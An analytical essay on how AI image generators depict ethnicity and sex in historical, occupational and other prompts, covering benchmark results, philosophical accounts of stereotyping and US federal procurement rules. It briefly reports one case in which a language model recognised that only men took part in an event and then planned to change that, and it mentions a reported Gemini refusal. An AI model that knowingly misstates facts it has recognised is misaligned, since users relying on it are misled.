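| The same, with facts the language model recalled | 80.0% | 66.1% | 1.5 |
| The same, with facts retrieved from Wikipedia | 78.2% | 68.6% | 1.0 |

The scoring is generous because it gives credit for every group a picture correctly leaves out. A picture of the founders as White, Black and East Asian men would get five of the seven groups right and score 71%.

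Wan and colleagues report that diversity instructions reduced factual accuracy by 11.03% on average. This is almost certainly a relative fall, because the 181.66% rise reported beside it, in divergence from the real level of diversity, is the average of DALL·E 3's relative changes. In the table, accuracy on which groups were present fell by about eight percentage points. The results on ethnicity are more reliable than those on sex, because the paper gives identical sets of four numbers for both models in one of the sex conditions, probably by mistake.

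DALL·E 3 was often wrong even when the prompt didn't ask it to vary the people shown. Its pictures from these plain prompts had an average of 1.3 more ethnic groups than the record did. The software may have misread some faces, and some of the extra groups may come from OpenAI's prompt-rewriting step, which the company had used to add variety.

An image model that varies the founders when instructed to has followed its prompt. The fault lies in adding the instruction without checking whether the setting allows it, and a company can fix that without retraining the image model. Wan and colleagues tried this by having a language model work out the facts before writing the final prompt. General step-by-step reasoning restored the scores for ethnicity but mostly failed on sex. In some cases the language model's output correctly stated that only men had taken part in an event, then included a plan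 to change that. Giving the model facts to follow worked better, and with retrieved facts the pictures were more accurate on ethnicity than those from the plain prompt.

That success is partly due to the test's design. The retrieval step used the same Wikipedia searches that had produced the answer key, which gave the repaired pictures an advantage they would lose on questions Wikipedia covers badly.

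### Later tests of historical pictures

In March 2025 OpenAI reported its own test of whether its models produced ahistorical or unrealistic people. DALL·E 3 gave people the attributes OpenAI expected in 92% of pictures, and its successor in ChatGPT did so in 97%. OpenAI doesn't give the number of prompts, and it chose ones for which it thought the attributes should never vary. One of them, "a stereotypical Indian person", isn't about history. The test therefore shows that the newer model could handle clear cases, but not how it would handle doubtful ones.

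The same model drew a wider range of people when the prompt didn't specify who to show. The share of White people in its pictures of individuals fell from 90% to 67%. A model can therefore add variety on open prompts without losing accuracy on historical ones. DoFaiR found a trade-off because its instruction applied to every prompt.

De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić (2025), in *Synthetic History*, tested three downloadable models on a much larger scale. They combined 100 everyday activities with ten periods, in prompts such as "A person listening to music in the 18th century", and made ten pictures of each with every model, 30,000 in all. They found that the pictures did not match plausible proportions of ethnic groups and sexes, but they based those proportions on language models' estimates, not historical records. The prompts also name no country. Somebody listening to music in the eighteenth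 century could have been in Lagos, Kyoto or Vienna, so a picture of a person of any ethnicity could be correct.

The study's results on objects are easier to interpret, because some objects did not exist in the period shown. The models put headphones in the eighteenth century, a laptop in the 1930s and a smartphone in the 1950s. Stable Diffusion XL made 93% of its seventeenth-century scenes look like engravings, and each of the three models made at least 73% of its 1910s scenes monochrome. These styles make ethnicity harder to measure, because engravings and monochrome photographs show less about skin colour.

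### What the record excludes and what pictures leave out

People can mistake a familiar image of the past for the record itself. The table separates the two for four prompts.

| Prompt | What the record excludes | What it allows, though familiar pictures often omit it |
|---|---|---|
| A pope | Women | Black and Asian men |
| Vikings | A mostly non-White crew | Women in Viking settlements, and an occasional outsider |
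| A medieval English town | The ethnic mix of modern London | Women brewing and selling ale, and foreign merchants |
| A 1940s US Army unit | For most of the decade, routine mixing of Black and White soldiers in the ranks | All-Black units, Japanese American units and women's units |

Of the two people in Gemini's pictures of a pope, only the Indian woman conflicted with Church rules, which allow only men to be pope. A Black pope was plausible, and The Washington Post noted that several of the cardinals then considered possible successors to Pope Francis were Black men from African countries. A request for "the Pope" in 2026 refers to a specific person, Leo XIV, so his appearance is as fixed as Washington's.

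The Washington Post mentions Viking trade routes that reached Turkey and North Africa, and archaeological evidence of Black people in Viking-era Britain. This makes a Black trader in a port of the period reasonable. It is weaker support for a Black warrior on a longship, because living in Britain at the time didn't make someone a Viking. Gemini's results are also implausible as a set. If one Viking in a hundred had been non-White, a generous figure invented for this example, the chance of two random Vikings both being non-White would be one in 10,000.

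Even a request for a German soldier, seemingly the clearest case, has exceptions. In 1943 the German army included a regiment recruited from Indian prisoners of war, so a picture of an Indian man in German uniform could be accurate, perhaps for an article about that regiment. Gemini's pictures are still misleading as an answer to a general request, because they present very rare soldiers as typical. Likewise, two Black men served in the US Senate in the 1870s, so a picture of "a senator from the 1800s" could accurately show a Black man but not a woman.

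Most people in a medieval English town would be White, but the setting doesn't determine each person's ethnicity. One darker-skinned sailor at the docks would be unusual but possible. Leaving out women would be a worse mistake, since they made up about half the population and did much of the brewing. A system that copied familiar pictures of knights, monks and blacksmiths could easily leave them out, even if everyone it showed fit the setting.

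The army unit shows why a system sometimes has to choose the makeup of a group as a whole instead of choosing each person separately. Black and White soldiers generally served in different units until after President Truman ordered desegregation in 1948, although White officers often commanded Black units. Suppose that one soldier in ten was Black and that a system picked ten soldiers at random from the whole army. Its pictures would match the overall share of Black soldiers on average, but about 65% of them would show a mixed unit, which army policy ruled out for most of the decade. Either an all-White or an all-Black unit would be correct.

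A historical reference can determine the ethnicity and sex of the people in a picture only if the picture shows the historical people themselves. "Children performing a play about the Founding Fathers" describes a modern cast, and "a Viking festival in Yorkshire" modern visitors. A system that reacted only to the words "Founding Fathers" would wrongly give every child in the play the same ethnicity and sex.

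### When treating groups alike is the mistake

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, use Gemini's images of diverse Nazis to introduce a wider criticism of how researchers measure fairness. Many tests, including 32 of the 37 language-model fairness benchmarks they reviewed, count any difference between groups as bias. A model can get a perfect score on these tests by ignoring group differences altogether, but it will then be wrong whenever a difference is real and relevant. Their examples include Gemini recommending Benedict Cumberbatch to play the last emperor of China, and Claude stating that the American military has the same fitness requirements for men and women.

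Eight sets of 2,000 questions test models for "difference awareness". In half of each set, the correct answer distinguishes between groups, and in the other half it treats them the same. One question asks whether a synagogue hiring an executive director may restrict its search to Reform Jews or to Presbyterians, and the correct answer is Reform Jews. One measure is how often a model is right on the questions that require a distinction. A model that always treats groups alike scores zero. A second measure penalises a model for distinguishing between groups when it shouldn't, so a model can't do well by always distinguishing between them.

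The paper also separates questions of fact, such as whether the founders were White men, from questions of value, such as whether it is worse to insult one group than another. Four of the eight sets contain questions of value, including some about affirmative action and cultural appropriation. Many people would dispute the paper's answers to these, and Wang and colleagues accept that users may prefer different values. The argument for drawing the founders accurately doesn't depend on those answers. Wang and colleagues put incomplete sentences such as "The woman worked as..." in a third category, because nothing in them indicates whether the answer should reflect the world as it is or as it should be. The image prompt "A nurse at work" is ambiguous in much the same way.

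Wang and colleagues tested ten models and found that existing methods for reducing bias can worsen difference awareness. They tested text, not images, but Gemini's images of the American founders are an example of the same problem.

*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) offers another explanation for the poor results. It argues that models may recognise the relevant difference but default to equal treatment because that is easier than working out what the difference implies. Across four benchmarks and ten models, results were significantly better when the model first identified any difference that mattered in the context and then decided than when it answered in one step. An image system could likewise first establish whether "a senator from the 1800s" fixes anyone's sex or ethnicity, then apply its rule on variety only to what remains open. DoFaiR's results suggest that the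 first step needs facts as well as reasoning.

### The American order on "woke AI"

Gemini's images became part of the justification for Executive Order 14319, which President Trump signed on 23 July 2025 and the Federal Register published as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). The order says that one major model changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings because it was "trained to prioritize DEI requirements at the cost of accuracy" (DEI stands for diversity, equity and inclusion). It adds that "another AI model" refused to produce images celebrating the achievements of White people. Fox had reported that refusal from Gemini, so the order may have counted one product twice. Of the order's three historical examples, only the Founding Fathers fix both the race and the sex of the people shown.

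The order tells federal agencies to buy only large language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must be truthful when a user wants factual information, and must prioritise historical accuracy. Under "ideological neutrality", developers must not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's output unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. Showing a Black Founding Father to a director who requests one for the stage should be acceptable under both, since the director isn't asking for facts and has prompted the casting. A hidden rule that changed the founders' appearance in a history lesson would be much harder to defend.

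Although the order begins with complaints about pictures, it defines a large language model as one that gives "natural-language responses". The order left the White House budget office (OMB) to set out when agencies should apply the principles to other kinds of AI. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) supplied that guidance on 11 December. For image tools, agencies need only use it, "where practicable", to inform their requests for documents from sellers. For language models, agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their buying rules. Sellers must provide an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, instructions for users and a way to report violations. Agencies may also ask for the system prompt and the results of bias tests. The guidance expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

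Agencies were applying the principles differently by late 2026. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, first drafted a clause requiring contractors to make commercial efforts to ensure compliance. According to the law firm Jenner & Block, its June draft dropped that qualifier. The version in force since October is much softer. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the phrase "unbiased AI principles" has mostly gone, along with the ban on partisan or ideological judgments. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately, though the government may still test for bias and for "unsolicited ideological content". The Pentagon kept the original language. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, describes a memo of 20 October that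 makes compliance mandatory and gives contracting staff templates to enforce the principles.

Businesses had objected that the duties were vague and fell on the wrong companies. In *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, Will (2026) quotes a contractors' coalition saying that its members often can't guarantee the neutrality of a model somebody else built. This complaint is fair from a reseller but weaker from a developer that writes its own rules for varying the people in images.

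Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, argues that the guidance is too weak. Agencies have to change existing contracts only as far as practicable, and the government has kept expanding its use of xAI's Grok, even though civil society groups, including Hickok's own, have complained that the model is neither objective nor neutral. Hickok also argues that language models have no way to determine what is factual. That claim is too strong for systems that can look things up, since retrieved facts improved DALL·E 3's historical pictures.

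Hickok's objection to letting sellers evaluate themselves is more convincing. OpenAI's score of 97% for historical and realistic accuracy comes from a test the company designed, ran and marked itself. An agency would learn more about whether a model draws nineteenth-century senators correctly by choosing its own prompts and checking the pictures against the Senate's membership records.

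## When a statistically accurate picture is still a stereotype

A prompt for "a chief executive" doesn't specify ethnicity or sex, although a person in that job is more likely to be a man. Langston (2015) put women's share of American chief executives at 27%. A system that drew women in 27% of its pictures of chief executives would match that figure, and its developer could argue that it showed the world as it is. The argument has some force, but it relies on a disputed definition of a stereotype and on a level of accuracy that image systems seldom reach.

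### What counts as a stereotype

The philosopher Blum (2004), in *Stereotypes And Stereotyping*, defines a stereotype as a false or misleading generalisation about a group, held so rigidly that contrary evidence rarely changes it. If someone grows up believing that people from the American Midwest are unfriendly, but drops the belief after visiting and meeting plenty of friendly people, the belief was a false generalisation but not a stereotype. Someone who keeps meeting generous members of a group and still thinks of the group as stingy is stereotyping it.

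Blum also rejects the common idea that stereotypes contain a "kernel of truth". Some members of every group are stingy, so the fact that some Jews are doesn't distinguish Jews from anyone else. A real difference between groups doesn't justify a stereotype either. If 6% of one group and 3% of another drank too much (invented figures), the first group would have twice the rate. But "They are drunkards" implies that most members drink too much, when 94% would not. Blum doesn't want people to ignore true comparisons, because figures on income, health and education help to show how unjust a society is.

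In *What's Wrong with Stereotypes?*, Beeghly argues that stereotypes needn't be false. People usually express them without "all" or "most", as in "women are empathetic", and that sentence could be true if women are more empathetic on average, yet still do harm. Beeghly's example is *Nguyen v. INS*, a 2001 US Supreme Court case about a law that made it harder for unmarried American fathers than for unmarried mothers to pass citizenship to a child born abroad. Justice Kennedy wrote for the majority that mothers really do have a better chance of forming a bond with the child, so this was "not a stereotype". Justice O'Connor replied that a stereotype can have evidence behind it and still be an unlawful basis for treating people differently. The plaintiff, who had lived with his father in Texas since he was six, lost his claim to citizenship.

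In an earlier paper, *What is a Stereotype?* (2015), Beeghly defends a descriptive view, on which stereotyping isn't always objectionable. "Grandparents are wise" is a stereotype, but it encourages respect for older people. Beeghly borrows a term from the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins and calls cultural stereotypes "controlling" images or ideas, because they influence how people see and treat a group.

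The two accounts disagree less about pictures than about sentences. A portrait of a chief executive makes no statement that could be true or false, and Blum accepts that people absorb associations from imagery without considering the matching generalisation. The main difference is that under Blum's account a company can answer a charge of stereotyping by showing that its pictures match the facts and don't mislead anyone, while under Beeghly's it must also show that they do no harm. Beeghly's account suits generated pictures better, because it leaves open whether statistically accurate pictures do harm.

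### Nobody to misjudge

The common objection that stereotyping fails to treat someone as an individual applies to a generated picture only if it shows a real person. An employer who wrongly assumes that a female applicant can't lead harms her, but an invented chief executive has no abilities to misjudge. Any wrong in pictures of invented people must therefore lie in their effect on viewers or in what they together convey about a group.

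It usually takes many pictures to spread a stereotype or to insult the people it describes. One picture of a male chief executive is unremarkable, but a hundred without a woman among them suggest that women don't run companies. If a careers office hung up all hundred, they could also insult its female students, even if they didn't change what any of those students believed.

Showing that an image insults people is harder than showing that it gives viewers a false belief. Puddifoot (2026, *Book Review*), reviewing Beeghly's 2025 book on stereotyping, objects that a theory can't settle disputes if it lists many separate wrongs but has no agreed way to decide when one is present. A company and its critics could agree on every number and still disagree about whether the pictures are disrespectful. Evidence about what viewers learn from the pictures is more likely to persuade both sides.

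### The argument that base rates are neutral

A careful version of the developer's defence has five premises:

1. The share of a group in a role is a fact that the system didn't create.
2. That share describes the people the prompt asks for.
3. The system draws the group at that rate.
4. Viewers who see people at their real rate learn nothing false.
5. Pictures that teach nothing false are neutral.

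The first premise is the safest, at least where someone has counted, but matching the count to the prompt is harder. Ferreira (2024), in *Using complex prompts to identify fine-grained biases in image generation through ChatGPT-4o*, points out that "a technology conference" has no correct makeup until someone says where and when it takes place, since a conference in Nairobi would look different from one in Silicon Valley. Similarly, the 27% figure describes one country at one time, but the prompt "a chief executive" doesn't specify a country or a date.

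The last premise confuses two meanings of "neutral". An accurate set of portraits adds no distortion, which has some value, but its effects can still favour one group, for example if a girl who sees mostly male bosses decides that the job isn't for her. The majority in *Nguyen* moved from "this is true" to "this is fair" in the same way.

Even a correct number can lead people to a false conclusion. *Beyond accuracy* (Munton, 2019) distinguishes a statistic's accuracy from its *projectability*, which is how far people can legitimately extend it to new cases. The Hear This Idea podcast page *Jessie Munton on Prejudice, Perception, and Search Engines* gives an example in which someone knows that a high proportion of Dalmatians are infertile, and so tells a friend that there is no need to have her Dalmatian spayed. The advice is wrong, since those dogs are infertile only because vets have spayed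 them.

The share of women among chief executives likewise depends partly on whom companies hired and promoted decades ago. It doesn't show how many women could do the job, or how many will be doing it in 2050. A newspaper article can explain the figure, but viewers of a portrait have to supply their own explanation, and some will decide that men are naturally suited to running companies. An illustrator generating images for a story set in 2050 would also get images that reflect a past share of women, without knowing it.

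### How far systems miss the base rate

*Amplification* means drawing a group more often than its base rate, which sometimes exaggerates a real majority. *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (Kay, Matuszek and Munson, 2015) found this in Google's image search, which ranks existing pictures rather than generating new ones. Across 45 occupations, the results exaggerated stereotypes and slightly underrepresented women overall.

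Amplification can also turn a minority into a majority. In *Seeing Is Believing?* (2025), Hartley and Fisher asked two free tools for the "face of a" doctor in each of 30 medical specialties. Both labelled all 1,200 pictures by sex. They dropped 25 they couldn't classify and compared the rest with recruits to specialty training in the English National Health Service (NHS). The search results for "CEO" in the table date from July 2013, according to the University of Washington's *Who's a CEO?* (2015).

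| Pictures | Women in the pictures | Women in the comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Google's top 100 results for "CEO" | 11% | 27% of US chief executives |
| Doctors drawn by Microsoft Designer (DALL·E 3) | 21% | 53% of NHS specialty recruits |
| Doctors drawn by Deep AI | 14% | 53% of NHS specialty recruits |

Across the two tools, 82% of the images showed men, while men were only 47% of the recruits. Neither tool produced a single image of a female general practitioner, orthopaedic surgeon or urologist. Chance is a poor explanation, given an average of forty images per specialty. Even if only one general practitioner in five were a woman, a random set of forty would include no women about once in 7,500 tries.

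Hartley and Fisher compared the pictures with people who entered specialty training between 2021 and 2023, although they sometimes call this group the workforce. Senior doctors are more often men, so the gap would be smaller for all working specialists, but it would still be large because women now make up about half of all registered doctors in Britain. The paper also reports that the tools underrepresented women in 28 of the 30 specialties, but its abstract lists three in which they overrepresented women, so the two counts can't both describe the combined pictures.

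Beldagli, Aydin and colleagues made a larger set of 4,400 pictures for *Visual representation bias in artificial intelligence–generated depictions* (2026). In July and August 2025, they used DALL·E 3, Midjourney, Leonardo AI and Gemini to depict ten roles in anaesthesia, pain medicine and intensive care. On average, 68.5% of the people were men, about 71% had light skin and only 2.9% had dark skin. The team didn't compare the pictures with real staff, so the study can't show how much the generators amplified any real imbalance.

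The models can't all be reflecting the same base rate. When asked for an anaesthesia technician, Leonardo drew men 5% of the time and DALL·E 3 did so 86% of the time. The gap narrowed when the prompt asked for ten people at once, and Midjourney's groups were almost evenly split between men and women.

Beldagli and colleagues conclude that the bias grows with rank. Their figures for single portraits, averaged across the four models, give only patchy support for this pattern in sex bias.

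| Share of men drawn | Trainee | Specialist | Head of department |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anaesthesia | 61% | 67% | 73% |
| Pain medicine | 75% | 74% | 79% |
| Intensive care | 80% | 58% | 75% |

In anaesthesia, the share of men rose with each step in seniority, but in intensive care the models drew trainees as men more often than heads of department. The pattern also depends on the model. DALL·E 3 drew 98% of heads of anaesthesia as men, while Midjourney drew 44% as men.

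One cause of amplification is that making the most likely guess for each picture produces an unrepresentative set. Suppose 80% of the people in a job are men. A system that always draws a man will match the sex of a randomly chosen worker 80% of the time, while one that draws men 80% of the time will match only 68% (0.8² + 0.2²). A model that learns to favour the most likely answer will therefore drift towards drawing only men, even if its training data has the right proportions. This can't explain why the tools drew so few female doctors if about half of doctors are women. That error more likely comes from training pictures in which most doctors are men.

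### What viewers take from the pictures

In Kay and colleagues' experiment, participants estimated how many men and women worked in an occupation, saw manipulated search results, and then estimated again. Labroots' *Google image search results can shift gender bias* reports that the manipulated results determined 7% of the later opinion on average. If this works like a weighted average, someone who thought an occupation was 50% women and then saw results with 10% women would lower the estimate to about 47%. The shift is small, and the experiment measured it only over a short period, but it came from one search, and people see pictures of workers every day.

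In *Online images amplify gender bias* (2024), Guilbeault and colleagues studied 3,495 social categories in more than a million images from Google, Wikipedia and the film database IMDb. The images linked categories to one sex more strongly than text from the same sites did. In an experiment, Americans who searched for images of occupations held more gender-typed beliefs afterwards than those who read descriptions.

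In a *Nature Human Behaviour* study of feedback between people and AI, Glickman and Sharot tested whether AI-generated images affect people's judgments. Participants repeatedly chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager. They then looked at Stable Diffusion's pictures of financial managers, 85% of which showed White men, and chose again. They picked White men about 32% of the time before seeing the pictures and about 38% afterward. A comparison group that looked at abstract patterns showed no such rise.

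These experiments tested skewed pictures, so they are evidence against amplification but not against accurate depiction. If exaggerated pictures move people's estimates away from the truth, accurate ones should move them towards it. To that extent, the claim that accurate pictures don't give people false beliefs is right.

Few viewers see the whole set of images. Someone reading an article about business sees one, or perhaps four. If a system draws chief executives as women 27% of the time, about 28% of its sets of four will contain only men (0.73⁴). Unlike a caption stating that 27% of chief executives are women, a picture doesn't show viewers how often the system draws women.

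People may then remember what they saw without attaching a percentage to it. The psychologists Bian and Cimpian argue that many stereotypes are generic beliefs, like "ducks lay eggs", which people accept even though male ducks don't. Such beliefs depend only loosely on statistics, so someone could know the right percentage and still think of chief executives as men. Defenders of stereotype accuracy reply, in SPSP's *Stereotype Accuracy is One of the Largest and Most Replicable Effects*, that examples about ducks are no direct evidence of how accurate people's beliefs about groups are. That is a fair point about people's estimates, but it does little to support the base-rate argument, because accurate estimates don't rule out a lopsided mental picture.

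Kay and colleagues also found that people gave higher ratings to search results that matched the stereotype for a job. A company that tunes its image model on user ratings could therefore amplify stereotypes further without intending to. Sean Munson, one of the researchers, hoped that search engine designers would at least be "making conscious choices" about this.

### Who helps and who receives help

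Counting groups also misses how people are portrayed. A system could draw the right number of women and still show them mainly in the background or emphasise their looks. In Ferreira's 80 pictures of pastors, judges, poets and rappers, which ChatGPT-4o and DALL·E 3 made from short stories, women appeared in the background of 60 but were the main subject of only four. Hartley and Fisher noticed that the tools tended to give female doctors make-up, jewellery and prominent lips, especially dermatologists and plastic surgeons.

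A test of Google's Nano Banana Pro in December 2025 shows why each role needs its own base rate. Researchers gave it the prompt "volunteer helps children in Africa" tens of times. According to The Guardian's *Google's AI Nano Banana Pro accused of generating racialised 'white saviour' visuals*, all but two of the pictures showed a White woman surrounded by Black children, often with grass-roofed huts behind them. Some also had the logos of large charities, which the prompt didn't mention. Assuming there were at least twenty pictures, at least 90% followed the pattern.

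The inference that the children are Black is reasonable because most children in Africa are Black. A large set of images should include some children who look Egyptian or Moroccan, but a picture of Black children is a fair response to the prompt.

The inference about the helper is much weaker. Most people who look after children in Africa are Africans, including teachers, health workers and neighbours who volunteer, so the location should, if anything, make a Black volunteer more likely. The system seems to have treated "volunteer" as "visitor from the West". The prompt didn't specify a foreigner, so the inference shouldn't be based on foreign volunteers, many of whom may well be White women.

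In *The elephant in the room*, Alenichev, Kingori and colleagues (2024) trace pictures of the suffering African child and the White rescuer to decades of charity campaigns, and other clichés to films and tourism. In 2014, Delta Air Lines used a giraffe to represent Ghana, which has no giraffes. In less than a minute of searching, the team found a website that offered volunteers the chance to help in Kenyan "rural villages" and encounter elephants. When they asked Midjourney 5.1 for pictures of doctors helping children in Africa, one showed an elephant in place of the doctor.

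Charities and travel companies chose those source photographs to appeal to Western donors and customers, so the photographs aren't a fair sample of who helps children in Africa. That holds even if they are all genuine and the White volunteers in them did useful work. A model that reproduced their proportions exactly would still misrepresent who helps children there.

Generated pictures can then enter the pool used to train later models. Alenichev and colleagues list Amnesty International, Plan International and the World Health Organization among the bodies that have used AI images, which are cheaper than sending a photographer and raise no problem of consent from the people shown. Suppose that 30% of the helpers in a pool of pictures are Black, that a model trained on the pool draws Black helpers only two-thirds as often as they appear in it, and that its output makes up a quarter of the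 next pool. The share falls to 27.5% after one round and to about 19% after five. These numbers are invented, but if the model had reproduced the 30% exactly, the share would have stayed at 30%. Feedback therefore makes amplification worse but doesn't cause it when the model is accurate. An accurate model would still slow change, because its pictures would keep repeating old proportions after the real ones had changed.

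Alenichev and colleagues consider technical repairs a short-term comfort that doesn't change the real photographs or their history. They are right that repairing a generator wouldn't change the charity archives. But a clinic in Accra that needs a leaflet this week would benefit from a generator that showed a Ghanaian volunteer by default.

### When a correction misinforms

A company worried about stereotypes could instead show women as half of all chief executives. If viewers learn from pictures, some may conclude from these that boardrooms are already equal. Blum's point about comparative statistics applies here, since people can't object to an inequality they don't know exists.

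Ferreira found this kind of correction in text. When asked to give demographic details to the pastors in 20 short stories, ChatGPT-4o made ten women. Only five pastors were White, and the rest were split almost evenly among Black, Latino, Asian and Middle Eastern. That is far from the makeup of the American clergy. Ferreira compares such fixes to moving a bump in a carpet, because the system no longer represents the group at all.

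A company that wants to reduce false impressions can't assume that either an even split or its existing default is more accurate, because that depends on the job. Women were 27% of chief executives, so an even split would be off by 23 points, while Google's 11% was off by 16. For NHS specialty recruits, an even split would be off by 3 points, while the tools that Hartley and Fisher tested were off by 35.

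How a picture is used also matters. Forty portraits in an article about who runs American companies look like a sample, so readers will reasonably take the proportions as information. A single portrait on the cover of a business-school brochure can't show a proportion such as 27% female, so a man or a woman would be equally accurate, and choosing a woman deceives nobody.

### The group that goes without saying

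A system can also err by treating one group as people in general and the others as special cases. Sociologists call this *exnomination* because the dominant group goes unnamed. Balestrio got almost entirely White faces for "a person" and its near-synonyms, which is one sign of it. Base rates can't justify this result, since most people aren't White.

Ferreira looked for settings in which the system departs from this default. All 20 pastors and all 20 judges were White men. Of the 20 poets, who gave radio interviews, lectured or wrote alone in cafés, 19 were White. The other appeared at a "cultural festival", in what looked like a performance by a group from the Indian subcontinent. The story for that picture didn't mention India or anyone's ethnicity. The system seems to have associated "cultural" with a foreign culture, although a poetry reading in a café is also a cultural event.

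The evidence is thin because Ferreira labelled all 80 pictures alone, the study dates from 2024, and one poet is too few to establish a rule. The pictures of judges are stronger evidence because the pattern was so uniform. The people on trial were White too, which avoided the stereotype of the non-White criminal by leaving almost all non-White people out of the courtroom. A company that checks only for insulting pictures of minorities would count this as a success.

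A check against base rates can also miss a stereotype. Suppose 20% of poets are non-White and 20% of poetry prompts mention a cultural festival. A system that drew every festival poet as non-White and every other poet as White would match the base rate exactly, but it would never show a non-White poet writing in a café.

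## How far a restaurant, a league, a job or an illness should decide who appears

Most contextual cues only shift the odds on who appears. We can write the inference they support as P(attribute | cue), the probability that someone has an attribute given the cue in the prompt. For nurses in the United States, P(woman | nurse) is about 0.88. That number alone doesn't tell a system whom to draw, because it could apply any of three rules:

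- draw the likeliest value every time
- draw each value in proportion to its probability
- draw every value equally often

| Rule | Men in 1,000 pictures of nurses | Sets of four with only women |
|---|---|---|
| Likeliest value | 0 | 100% |
| In proportion | About 120 | 60% |
| Evenly | About 500 | 6% |

Always drawing the most likely ethnicity or sex is the extreme case of amplification, because the result depends only on which group is largest. Every nurse drawn would be a woman even if only 51% of nurses were women, and every one would be a man if that share fell to 49%.

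If a system gives each nurse it draws a 12% chance of being a man, a thousand pictures will reflect the proportion of men in the workforce, but someone who makes a single set of four still has a 60% chance (0.88⁴) of seeing only women. A system that plans the set as a whole can do slightly better. A set of four should average 0.48 men, so the system could put exactly one man in 48% of sets and none in the rest. Men would still make up 12% of the nurses drawn, but they would appear in 48% of sets instead of 40%.

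Giving each sex an equal chance shows both sexes in seven sets out of eight, but it also shows more than four times the actual share of men in nursing. This method is also hard to apply to ethnicity, because the result depends on how many groups are on the list. A third of the nurses would be White with the three labels that Raza and colleagues used, but a seventh would be with the seven groups in the DoFaiR history benchmark.

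### Nurses

The 88% figure comes from HRSA's *2022 National Sample Survey of Registered Nurses Snapshot* (2024), which covers 49,234 registered nurses in a US government survey. Men were 12% of the workforce. (The fact sheet puts this at approximately 140,000 men, but 12% of the 3.5 million working nurses would be about 420,000.) *2024 Study Highlights*, from NCSBN, the council of American nursing regulators, puts men at 10% in a later survey that also includes licensed nurses who aren't working. Worldwide, 85% of nurses are women, according to WHO's *Nursing workforce grows, but inequities threaten global health goals* (2025). The choice between these figures matters little for sex, because under any of them about half to two-thirds of proportional sets of four would show only women.

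The choice of survey matters more for ethnicity. HRSA's survey found that 65% of working nurses were White, while NCSBN's found 77%. Nursa's *Nursing demographics*, a staffing company's compilation of both surveys, explains that NCSBN asks about Hispanic origin separately, so its White figure includes Hispanic nurses who also describe themselves as White. HRSA's figure excludes them. A developer who wants generated images to match the workforce has to decide which definition of "White" to use.

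Naming a place or a specialty changes the expected share of men far more than switching surveys does. The shares below come from Nursa's compilation, except for the worldwide figure.

| Cue | Men | Proportional sets of four with only women |
|---|---|---|
| A nurse, worldwide | 15% | 52% |
| A nurse in the US state of Georgia | 6.2% | 77% |
| A nurse in Nevada | 19.7% | 42% |
| An American nurse anaesthetist | About 42% | 11% |
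| An American maternal and child health nurse | 0.6% | 98% |

Under the likeliest-value rule, a system would draw only women for every row, even for nurse anaesthetists. It would draw only men in countries where most nurses are men. Down To Earth's *New WHO report warns of worsening global nursing shortage* notes that this is the case in 15 of the 150 countries that reported figures, ten of them in Africa. A system that applied American figures to a clinic in one of those countries would wrongly treat women as the majority of nurses.

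Image models don't reliably follow any of the three rules. Raza and colleagues gave the same five systems a plain nurse prompt and one that also told them to ensure diversity of gender and ethnicity and to avoid stereotypes. The ethnicity percentages cover only faces labelled Asian, Black or White.

| System | Women, plain prompt | Women, with instruction | Ethnicity, plain prompt | Ethnicity, with instruction |
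|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 30% | 29% | All Asian | 80% Asian, 20% White |
| Imagen 4 | 100% | 40% | All Asian | 60% Asian, 40% Black |
| FLUX.1-dev | 100% | 100% | 90% White, 10% Asian | 83% White, 17% Asian |
| Stable Diffusion XL Turbo | 100% | 100% | All White | All Black |
| Grok-2 Image | 100% | 100% | 70% White, 30% Asian | 70% Black, 30% Asian |

Given the plain prompt for a nurse, DALL·E 3 drew men in seven of its ten pictures. A system that drew men 12% of the time would produce that many about once in 30,000 tries, so something was pushing DALL·E 3 towards men. OpenAI's prompt rewriting is a plausible cause, though the study can't confirm it. None of the five systems drew a Black nurse from the plain prompt, although 11% of American nurses are Black. If the systems drew Black nurses at that rate, fewer than one in 300 sets of fifty pictures would include no Black nurses.

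Across all five jobs, the instruction added women much more readily than men. The share of women rose among software engineers in every system and among chief executives in four of the five. Among nurses and teachers, where most systems already drew women, the share of men rose by more than ten points only for Imagen 4's nurses. The word "diversity" seems to have led the models to add women, even to a job where women are already the large majority. With ten pictures per cell, though, the smaller changes could be noise.

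The models may also have been unable to follow the instruction. It called for diversity "across the batch", but the sample code in the paper's appendix requests one picture at a time. A model that generates each nurse separately has no information about the other nine. If it responds to the instruction the same way every time, all ten nurses will have the same ethnicity, as happened with Stable Diffusion XL Turbo.

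An ordinary program outside the model could fix this by choosing the mix of sexes and ethnicities first, then sending separate, explicit prompts such as "a male nurse" or "a Black female nurse". This works only as well as the model follows explicit requests.

### Leagues

A women's league determines its players' sex but only makes some ethnicities more likely. Of the 141 players in the Women's National Basketball Association (WNBA) in the 2023 season, 63.8% were Black, 19.1% were White, 10.6% reported two or more races, and two players were Asian (Bouchet, 2023, *The 2023 Racial and Gender Report Card*). In the men's league, the NBA, 70.4% were Black and 17.5% were White (Lapchick, 2023, in a report of the same title). Both reports come from the same institute at the University of Central Florida and use data the leagues supplied.

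If an image generator always chose the most likely ethnicity, every WNBA line-up it drew would be five Black women. If it instead gave each player a 63.8% chance of being Black, matching the league's share, about 89% of line-ups would include at least one player who isn't Black (1 − 0.638⁵), as most real line-ups probably do.

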